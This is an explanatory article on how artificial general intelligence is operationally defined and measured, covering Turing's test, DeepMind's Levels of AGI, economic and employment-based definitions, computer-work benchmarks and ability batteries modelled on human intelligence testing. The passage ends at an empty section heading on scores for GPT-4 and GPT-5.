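# Operational definitions of AGI: general intelligence measured by tasks done at a screen, and what such measures leave out

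## What is an operational definition of AGI, and why do most stop at the screen?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability, in contrast to a program that does one job, such as playing chess. Researchers agree on little beyond that. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote that the AI community disputes what AGI means and even "whether it means anything coherent at all", while large companies and governments make important decisions based on what they expect from it. A company that announces AGI and a sceptic who denies it may mean different things by the term.

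An operational definition fixes a concept by the procedure people use to test for it. The idea goes back to the physicist P. W. Bridgman, who held in 1927 that a "concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) calls that sentence drastic, and most uses of the idea are milder. For example, two people who disagree about whether a bath is hot can agree that "hot" means above 40 degrees and measure the water with a thermometer. That settles the dispute, provided that they don't take the reading right under the tap, where the temperature may differ from the rest of the bath.

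A test used to define AGI may not measure general intelligence. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures its construct validity. The problem hardly arises on Bridgman's strict view, where AGI is simply a certain score. But then each test defines its own concept, and whether a system counts as AGI depends on the test. Anyone who complains that a machine passed a test without being intelligent is treating intelligence as something other than the score, which the strict view rules out.

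Someone who passes a bar exam can usually do many other things that lawyers do, because in people those abilities tend to come together. Mitchell doubts that the same inference holds for machines. She told Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that exams built for people fail to distinguish a system that regurgitates its training data from one that learns flexibly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly wrote in 2023 that developers do not disclose what their models are trained on. Because that material quite possibly includes sample law and medical exams, he argued, an outsider cannot tell whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it.

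### Turing's game

Alan Turing proposed the first well-known operational test of machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He began with the question "Can machines think?" but refused to answer it by studying how people ordinarily use the words, since that would amount to an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out from their written answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing's new question is whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

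Turing restricted his test to typed exchange on purpose, to keep irrelevant differences out. He wanted "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man", so the interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players, and cannot demand practical demonstrations of anything they boast about. His ideal arrangement was a teleprinter between two rooms. He saw no more sense in penalising a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition than in penalising a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The restriction to typed exchange is almost half a century older than the term AGI.

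Turing claimed less for the imitation game than people often suppose. He called it a "criterion", but did not say that thinking consists in winning it. He granted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose, and called this a very strong objection. He replied only that the objection need not trouble anyone if some machine does play well. On that reading, passing is some evidence that a machine thinks, but a machine that fails may think too.

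The opposite worry is that a machine might pass for the wrong reasons, and one of Turing's sample exchanges hints at this. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is too low by 100. Being too good at arithmetic could reveal that a player is a machine. The game therefore measures resemblance to a person, which only partly overlaps with ability.

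Turing did make a prediction that others could check. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play the game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a group mostly from Google DeepMind, later reviewed nine definitions of AGI and AGI-like concepts, starting with Turing's, in *Position*, a paper better known by its subtitle, Levels of AGI. They judged that modern language models pass some versions of the game (Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported such a pass in 2025) and that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. They concluded that the game is not an adequate measure of AGI.

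### Who named AGI, and what they meant

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Gubrud wrote in 1997 for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. The paper is about the danger of a new arms race. By AGI he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can work with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise call for human intelligence. His examples include running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. It did not matter to him whether such systems were conscious.

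Gubrud's definition doesn't quite demand robots. He wrote of replacing human brains, and a system could run a mine without operating the drill itself. But proving that such a system worked would still mean checking results in the physical world, such as whether the mine produced ore and the aeroplane landed.

The people who made the term popular did not know of his paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about ambitious AI projects with the provisional title "Real AI". He knew the title would annoy colleagues, so he asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Morris and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001. DeepMind's *The road to AGI* describes Legg as the man who coined the term, but he reinvented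 it after it had already been used.

Goertzel had doubts about every word of the term "AGI". He pointed out that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is. He did like that the term echoed the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on others.

At this stage, the term AGI served more to rally researchers than to measure progress. Mitchell told Scientific American that it expressed frustration with a field absorbed in single tasks, with the chess computer Deep Blue as the main example. Joanna Bryson, an ethics and technology professor who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as pejorative because it implied that everyone outside the group was wasting time on frivolous aims. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said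 that many researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. He and Bruce Klein organised a first workshop in Bethesda in 2006, and a conference series followed from 2008, with a policy of strict neutrality about methods. The movement probably had little interest in an exact test because it was trying to include everyone.

Many later definitions of AGI follow Legg's. In conversation with Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said that by AGI he means a machine that can do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do", and possibly more. His 2008 thesis had tried to define intelligence in purely mathematical terms, as success across an enormous space of possible environments, with simpler environments given more weight. But how simple an environment is depends on the abstract computer used to describe it (the "reference machine"),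 and there is no mathematical basis for choosing one. Different choices give different weights. The measure was also not computable. Without a neutral standard, Legg came to think that human intelligence in a human-like environment was the natural choice, since we know that it exists and that it has changed the world.

He also described how one might apply it. Testers would compare the machine's results with people's on a broad suite of cognitive tests, then invite others to look for any task that humans typically manage and the machine does not. If they try hard and find none, Legg would call the system an AGI for all practical purposes, though he grants that no suite can contain everything people can do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports a stricter version, in which teams search for months with full access to the system.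 Searching for failures partly addresses the concern about validity, because developers can train a system for a fixed suite, on purpose or by accident, but will find it much harder to prepare for new tasks chosen by people trying to make it fail.

### From all human work to a desk with a computer

The word "cognitive" in Legg's formula excludes physical tasks. Mitchell says in Tech & Learning's *AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)* that the goal in the 1950s and 1960s was a machine that could do everything humans do, including fixing the plumbing. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics" and have a fight. In the years that followed, computers did complex mathematics while robots struggled with laundry and doorknobs. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the pattern that things people find easy tend to be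 hard for machines, and the reverse.

Scientific American reports Mitchell's view that definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that AI would not soon be able to do physical work. AGI came to mean mastering cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. On the radio programme Science Friday, she called the word "cognitive" a caveat because it leaves out physical jobs such as reroofing a house, which ChatGPT is not going to do.

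Most definitions of AGI stop at the screen at least partly because machines' physical abilities lag behind the rest, which Morris and colleagues mention when they explain why they leave those abilities out. But there are also reasons of principle. Turing excluded physical abilities in 1950, long before there were household robots, because he thought skin and muscle had nothing to do with whether a machine could think. Morris and colleagues hold that physical skill makes a system more general but isn't a precondition of generality. Convenience must also play a part, since an examiner can put the same typed question to a person and a program, repeat it a thousand times and often have software mark the answers. Tests in a kitchen or on a building site can't be run that way.

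The move to the connected computer also made it harder to justify testing a machine without tools, an effect that gets less attention. A person at such a computer has a search engine, a calculator and somewhere to keep notes. If that person sets the standard, the machine should arguably have them too.

Definitions of AGI differ in how clearly they exclude physical work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Tech & Learning reads this as covering physical jobs, but Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include them, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. An operational definition ought to prevent this kind of disagreement. *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, leaves less room for it. Its working definition covers the vast majority of non-physical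 work, at expert level, including complex projects that last for months.

### Five choices

Anyone who writes a definition of AGI has to decide which tasks count, which people to compare the system with, how well and how reliably it must perform, what tools it may use, and whether it needs a body. Whoever runs the test will decide anything the definition doesn't specify.

The choice of tasks is the least technical of these, though it often looks like the most. No test can cover everything, so someone has to choose what to include based on their view of what matters. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticises definitions of AGI for presenting the topic as technical while making value-laden choices implicitly. For example, Morris and colleagues observe that a definition based on economic value may miss artistic creativity or emotional intelligence except where these happen to earn money. Mitchell's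 objection goes further. She told the Santa Fe Institute in April 2026 that cognitive scientists think of intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks", and if that is right, adding more tasks will not help. Lists of tasks also become less useful as top scores get so high that a test no longer separates one system from another, which researchers call saturation.

Comparing AI with people requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group on the same test. The group varies widely between definitions, so the same score can meet one definition's standard and fall short of another's. Legg means typical people, and METR means experts. For all but their lowest grade of AGI, Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so they would judge English writing against people fluent and literate in English. The October 2025 definition by Dan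 Hendrycks and some thirty co-authors, which appears in Marcus's *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, uses "a well-educated adult".

In 2023, Marcus and Legg disagreed about the level of performance and reliability that AGI requires. Legg had written that AGI meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks", and that he thought it was not far off. Marcus answered that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human, because people expect calculators to be right every time. He wanted "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The comparison with calculators is weak, since people get long sums wrong and are still considered generally intelligent. His broader point about reliability is stronger. Getting nine answers in ten right is good enough for a quiz but not for running a payroll, and an average score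 does not show whether a system is reliable enough for a particular job. Level of performance is also separate from breadth. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas counts the first large language models as general although they were barely articulate, while Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow.

Neither Legg's definition nor OpenAI's mentions tools. When a present-day model is tested, the software around it, called the harness, controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it has. Musser points out that language models can now use other computational modules to make up for their weaknesses. It may then be unclear how much of the score reflects the model's own ability. The same question arises with people. Turing described the human clerks whose calculations digital computers were to take over as having a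 book of rules, unlimited paper and perhaps a desk calculator.

A few proposals require a robot body. The "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. One of five tasks that Marcus proposed in 2022 was to work as a competent cook in any kitchen. The proposals from Legg, METR, and Morris and colleagues do not require a body.

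The choice of definition matters because AI capabilities have turned out to be very uneven. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time, as the policy researcher Helen Toner points out. Toner now expects that big gaps may separate the dates at which systems satisfy one definition and the next. Serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away. In September 2026, after OpenAI suggested that its new model Astra might be AGI or close to it, Musser wrote that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, and that by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

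## Can AGI be defined by which tasks a system does and how well?

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI paper is the most detailed attempt to define AGI by tasks. Morris and colleagues took six principles from their review of earlier definitions and built a rating scale on them. They have revised the paper since 2023, but its ratings of particular systems still date from September of that year.

### Six principles

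The first principle is that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works internally. An AGI therefore needn't think as people do or be conscious. Leaving out consciousness makes the definition easier to apply, since scientists have no agreed way of telling whether a machine is conscious. The principle also excludes Gubrud's requirement that AGI rival the brain in complexity. The networks behind current language models succeed without learning the way people do.

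Second, a definition should cover both generality, meaning how many kinds of task a system can do, and performance, meaning how well it does each. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI because they could handle so many topics, languages and kinds of task. Morris and colleagues answer that this breadth is not enough if the code or mathematics a model produces is not reliably correct.

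The third principle requires cognitive and metacognitive tasks and makes physical ones optional. Metacognition means monitoring and directing one's own thinking, and the paper's examples are learning a new task and knowing when to ask a person for help. A system that could do a thousand jobs but could not learn another would not meet this requirement.

Fourth, a system that can do the work is an AGI even if nobody employs it, because otherwise whether AGI existed would depend partly on the law and public opinion. Fifth, the tests should resemble tasks people value in ordinary life, whether economically, socially or artistically, even if such tests are harder to mark automatically. Researchers call this resemblance ecological validity. Finally, Morris and colleagues want a series of levels, like the ones the car industry uses for driving automation, rather than a single threshold.

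Judging a system by its potential can produce a different rating from testing it under realistic conditions. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL·E 2 as Expert, their third level, but say it may perform only at the second level, Competent, in practice because most users can't write the prompts that bring out its best work. The principle about potential supports the higher rating, while their call for benchmarks that approximate what users actually get seems to support the lower one.

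### The grid

The scale rates systems on both performance and generality. A narrow system does one clearly limited task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Performance needed | Narrow examples | General examples (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
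| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL·E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

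A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In 2023 ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues called it an Emerging AGI. They think Competent AGI best fits most earlier definitions, including Legg's, but they place OpenAI's charter definition higher, at Exceptional.

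Todd defends the comparison with skilled adults in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that beating a randomly selected person is not very interesting because employers hire specialists for most jobs. But by this standard no human being would qualify as Competent, since someone who matches the median tax accountant will not also match the median Portuguese translator, programmer and chemist. The level describes something closer to a competent workforce than to a competent person. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that individual people are generally intelligent despite performing unevenly, but they use the point only to argue that the pass mark should probably be below 100 per cent.

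"Levels of AGI" doesn't always keep to its own comparison group. It rates DALL·E 2 as Expert because the system makes better pictures than most people could draw, but the Expert level requires a system to match or beat about nine in ten of the people who *can* draw.

### How many tasks are "most"?

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. A system reaches the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 60 of them and the 40th percentile on the other 40. Is it a Competent AGI?

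Let $s(p)$ be the share of tasks on which the system reaches at least the $p$th percentile. Here $s(50) = 0.6$, $s(90) = 0.6$ and $s(99) = 0$. The system earns the level with threshold $p$ if

$$s(p) \geq q,$$

where $q$ is the share of tasks that counts as "most". The paper fixes $p$ for each level and leaves $q$ open. If anything over half will do, the system is Competent, and in fact it is an Expert AGI as well, because it clears the 90th percentile on the same 60 tasks. If $q$ is 0.9, it isn't even Competent and falls back to Emerging. Two examiners with identical results could disagree by two levels.

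The paper is unclear about whether the system in the example would qualify. In one place a system has to pass "the majority" of the benchmark, but elsewhere Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", which would count against this system. They leave the exact figure as an open research question.

Averaging the percentiles would hide the problem. The system's mean percentile is 73, but it may not count as a Competent AGI, depending on $q$. A system at the 55th percentile on every task has a lower mean but counts as one at any value of $q$.

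The share also depends on how the examiner divides up the work. Suppose a system passes six of ten broad tasks. If the examiner splits each of the four failures into three smaller tasks, and the system fails all of those too, it has passed only six of eighteen. It no longer passes a majority, even though its abilities haven't changed. Tasks have no natural unit, so "writing" could count as one task or fifty. The paper also raises the question of whether some tasks should be compulsory, but doesn't answer it. If learning a new skill is among the 40 failures in the first example, the third principle suggests that no number of other successes should make up for it.

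### The benchmark that the levels need

Morris and colleagues do not supply a benchmark, because they think building one is too complex and requires too many points of view for one team. They say it should cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and the learning of new skills. It might borrow from psychologists' tests of people, but only after someone has checked that those tests measure something useful in a machine.

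They put most weight on metacognition. One kind of task would have the system learn something new, including choosing how to learn it. Another would test whether it knows when to ask for help, which requires a fair idea of how well it is likely to do or has just done. They would also test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want. Some tasks would be open-ended or interactive, and people might have to judge the results. They leave open whether the people who set the human baseline may use tools, including AI tools.

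They want a "living" benchmark with an agreed way of adding tasks and, like Legg, would let testers refute a claim of AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken literally, this doesn't fit well with "most", since one failure can't refute a claim that allows for some. Their practical answer is that at some point the failures nobody has yet found will be too specialised to matter. That seems reasonable, but it leaves the testers to judge when to stop looking.

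### Generality in degrees

The grid has six rows for performance but only two columns for generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) call it a valuable starting point but argue that generality is a matter of degree. They say that forecasting a system's effects on the world requires knowing *how* narrow or general it is.

Their own scale starts at G.0, for a system that can do nothing in any field. A G.1 system masters one task, such as a single game, but can't transfer its ability even to closely related tasks. G.2 covers a family of related tasks, such as board games. G.3 covers several fields that require different mental abilities, G.4 covers most human cognitive fields, and G.5 covers all of them. They place the Go program AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools,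 at G.3.

The graded scale makes some distinctions that the grid misses. Morris and colleagues put both AlphaGo, which played only Go, and its successor AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi, in the narrow column. On the graded scale, AlphaZero would presumably move up to G.2. But the scale is coarse in the range where most of the argument about AGI takes place. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a level, although Claude could do much more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record that difference separately, under autonomy, goal complexity and the power to affect surroundings. The step to G.4 depends on the words "majority" and "successfully", so the problem with "most" recurs, this time for fields instead of tasks.

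The objection applies more to the grid than to the underlying definition. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given threshold. This is $s(p)$, which is a matter of degree, and they lose this information only when they sort systems into two columns. If testers published $s(p)$ for every threshold, readers could apply their own idea of "most", but they would still have to accept the testers' list of tasks.

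### Taking the list from the economy

Defining AGI by paid work avoids part of that problem, because employers have already decided which tasks are worth paying for. The best-known example is OpenAI's charter, which uses the standard of "most economically valuable work". This standard is stricter than Legg's definition because the system has to outperform people, not just match them, and has to work largely on its own. Todd interprets it to mean that an employer would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job.

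The charter doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. One could use economic value to count tasks, weighting each by the wages people earn from it, but wages change. If software did all bookkeeping for next to nothing, bookkeeping would soon make up very little of the economy's value, so the more completely machines took over the task, the less their success would count. An examiner would have to fix the weights at some date before the machines arrived.

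The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed something similar in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). His employment test replaces Turing's pass-or-fail game with a measure of progress: the fraction of paid human jobs, including physical ones, that machines can do acceptably. He recognized that engineers could raise this fraction by building a separate program for each job, which would automate the economy without producing a general system. He therefore urged researchers to build teachable systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs as a new employee does. The first of DeepMind's principles would exclude this condition because it concerns how a system gets its abilities, but the requirement that an AGI can learn new tasks restores much of it.

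In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which includes teaching the candidate. A judge designs several days of work for a remote employee. The candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom, but no webcam. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls while giving it feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the skilled professional.

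Nobody tells the candidate in advance what the work will be, so developers can't tune their models to it. Ng adds that a fixed set of questions covers only a small part of intelligence. He wants to keep the freedom that Turing gave the interrogator but drop the deception. In the Loebner Prize, a contest that staged Turing's game, programs did better by imitating human typing errors. Ng's proposal doesn't say how many judges and jobs the test would need. A system that passes the test as a call-centre operator has shown that it can learn call-centre work, but it should do the same for quite a few unrelated jobs before anyone calls it general. That would be expensive, because each job takes several days to test and needs a professional doing the same work for comparison.

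The strictest of these definitions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares the forecasts of a standing panel of AI experts with those of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts a system as AGI if it is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This requires the same performance as DeepMind's Expert level, but replaces "most" with "every". The panel's median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. A single occupation in which systems fell short would delay AGI in this sense, so machines could take over much office work well before these dates.

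Forecasts are very sensitive to this sort of wording. Sarma and colleagues report that in Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the extra time that deployment takes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. It seems more likely that people answer differently when they picture whole occupations rather than separate tasks, even though an occupation is made up of tasks.

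### Capability, deployment and profit

The difference between being able to do work and doing it matters more for these definitions than for any others. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when widely used products include it; and when it visibly affects productivity, jobs or national security. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no great effect on employment before 2045 could both be right.

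"Outperform" in OpenAI's charter can be read either way. If it means that a system could do better than people, a controlled trial might settle whether the system qualifies. If it means that the system already does better, we have to wait until employers, regulators and customers allow it to do the work. Morris and colleagues prefer definitions of the first kind, for the reason behind their fourth principle.

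Profit is an even less direct measure of capability, but two companies reportedly used it for a time to define AGI. The terms of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had built it. This gave OpenAI a motive to declare AGI early and Microsoft a motive to resist. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems capable of generating the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

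Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, though it suits a contract because accountants can estimate it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in net profit in 2024 without AGI, mostly from advertising. A system that could do every job in the world might earn nothing if its makers gave it away, or if competitors sold something just as good at cost. Morris and colleagues raise a related worry about DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman's proposed test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. The test is narrower than the charter's definition, and a system that pursues only money may do so in ways nobody wanted.

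The companies have since moved their contract away from the idea. In October 2025 they announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI. They did not publish the standard the panel would apply. Under an amendment announced in April 2026, a declaration of AGI no longer decides when OpenAI's payments to Microsoft stop, because the payments run until 2030, up to a total cap, whatever progress OpenAI's technology makes.

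### Results on computer work

Several benchmarks now test AI systems on the kind of work people do at a desk. Their scores measure how much of that work a system completes. DeepMind's levels depend on how a system ranks among skilled adults, so the scores cannot be converted into those levels.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), built by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. To file an expenses claim, for example, the system has to read the company's guidelines, find the right amounts among receipts, emails and bank records, look up the employee's details in an old report, and adjust when a new email changes the task halfway through. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user, who is played by another AI model. Trained annotators wrote about 90 per cent of the tasks after learning each field from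 tutorials, manuals and the software itself, so the tasks are realistic, but most were not written by people who work in those fields.

Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and graders check the final state of the computer, not the steps the system took to reach it. Software does most of the marking, while an AI judge accounts for 11.5 per cent of the total score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such results, describes two ways to calculate the overall result. Full completion is the share of tasks on which every checkpoint passes, and partial credit is the average share of checkpoints passed. A system that missed exactly one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would score zero on full completion and 96 per cent on partial credit, so one score is a poor guide to the other.

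The best system in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks in June 2026 and scored 54.8 per cent with partial credit. By late November, the top entry on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, for Claude Opus 5, showed 44.33 per cent full completion and 77.67 per cent with partial credit. A lower entry for Opus 5, at the same effort setting, shows 31.43 per cent full completion, and Snorkel AI gives no reason for the difference. Steel.dev, a company that collects published results, warns that the benchmark's June and August releases differ in their tasks and marking, which may account for some of the rise since June.

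In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the new model scored 72.6 per cent on a subset of the tasks that works without the internet. The fair comparison is with the scores on the same subset for Opus 5, 70.2 per cent, and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, 65.7 per cent. Astra's score counts partial credit, so it doesn't show how many tasks the model finished.

Agents' Last Exam is broader, with more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Systems work with real software on Windows and Linux, and fixed programs or AI judges compare the resulting files with hidden reference answers. OpenAI reports 59.3 per cent for Astra without naming the version of the test. Snorkel AI lists a top pass rate of 46.9 per cent on version 1.1, for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The test versions may differ, so these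 scores don't establish that the newer model is worse.

AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, sets tasks that run across several business applications, and a program checks only whether the right data ended up in the right places. Astra scored 41.4 per cent in OpenAI's table, against 31.4 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 18.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores vary widely with the type of work. On MBABench 2.0, where systems build financial models in spreadsheets, the best pass rate that Snorkel AI lists is 15.8 per cent, for Astra running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Astra's pass rate was 7.9 per cent in ChatGPT, so the result also depends on which product the model runs in.

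The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, comes closest to Todd's hiring test. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. All the models named above are newer, so the figure is a poor guide to their performance. The marking method is still useful, because a client would probably not pay for an animated film with its last scene missing.

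## Can general intelligence be scored ability by ability, as in human testing?

When an AI system gets an expenses claim wrong, you can't tell from its score whether it misread a receipt, forgot the company's rules or planned the job badly. Psychologists have spent a century trying to measure such abilities separately in people. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed doing the same for machines, and Google DeepMind followed with its own scheme in March 2026.

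### Where the list of abilities comes from

The 2025 proposal builds on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which groups mental abilities by how people's test scores correlate. People who know a lot of words tend to know a lot of facts, for example, and to do slightly better than average at puzzles with shapes. Psychologists use factor analysis to work out how few underlying abilities would account for such a pattern.

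In the simplest version, one general ability, $g$, contributes to every test. If everything is in standard deviations above or below the average, a person's score on test $j$ is

$$x_j = \lambda_j g + e_j,$$

where the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on $g$, and $e_j$ covers everything peculiar to that test, including luck. Provided that these leftovers are unrelated to $g$ and to one another, tests $j$ and $k$ correlate at $r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k$. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would therefore correlate at 0.56 (first and second), 0.48 (first and third) and 0.42 (second and third). The researcher sees only the correlations and works backwards:

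$$\lambda_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42}} = 0.8.$$

A single factor rarely fits a larger set of tests. If vocabulary and general facts scores correlate more strongly than their loadings on $g$ predict, the researcher adds a second factor that only those two share, and might call it knowledge. CHC theory came out of more than a century of this kind of work. Fourati (2025) describes its three layers in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, with $g$ at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

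The factors describe how people differ from one another, not how a brain works. If everybody had equally good memories, memory scores wouldn't correlate with anything and the theory would have no memory factor, though people would still depend on memory. Researchers also derived the list entirely from people, which matters when someone applies it to a machine.

### A battery for a well-educated adult

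*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". Its authors include Marcus, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Kevin McGrew, who helped to develop CHC theory. They adapt ten broad abilities from the theory, give each 10 per cent of the total score, and divide that among narrower abilities worth a few per cent each. A system that scores 100 per cent counts as an AGI under this definition.

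Hendrycks and colleagues set the standard at one capable person, not the combined expertise of everyone with a degree. They keep this standard separate from economic value, and they leave out movement and touch because they want to measure mental rather than physical ability.

Many of the tasks are easy for people. To test general knowledge, a tester might ask whether making a sandwich usually takes longer than baking a loaf of bread, or play "White Christmas" up to the last word of the first line and ask what comes next. The science questions are harder. A system gets full marks for science if it earns the top grade in two of three sciences on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit.

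The on-the-spot reasoning tasks are supposed to be new to the system. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside and walks to the till, and the system has to judge whether she is likely to know about the mould. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the system has to infer the rule for sorting cards from being told "right" or "wrong", then notice when the rule changes without warning. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, it has to find the rule behind a grid of shapes and fill in the missing piece. Hendrycks and colleagues hold two private sets of these matrices, each in a verbal and a visual version.

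To test whether a system stores new memories, the tester shows it something, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then asks about it in a fresh session with external tools switched off. The system might have to recall a limerick, a phone number, the plot of a 3,000-word story or the names of cartoon aliens. In another test, a user asks the system to use the Oxford comma, and after a week's worth of experience the tester checks whether it still does so without a reminder. Retrieving old knowledge is a separate ability, and partly made-up answers lower the system's score. To check for these, the tester asks questions such as how Napoleon won his South African campaign, although he never fought there.

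The pass marks are tougher than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Matching a typical well-educated adult is enough for verbal fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil in a minute, but full marks on Raven's matrices require the 90th percentile, and full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus. Very few graduates would score 100 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly acknowledge this by describing a perfect score as that of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the battery.

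The battery is a specification rather than software. Anyone can try the tasks on a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and publish an estimate for others to dispute. Where the specification names a dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good score on it as necessary but not sufficient. To guard against memorised answers, they advise rewording the questions and checking whether the score drops.

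### The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

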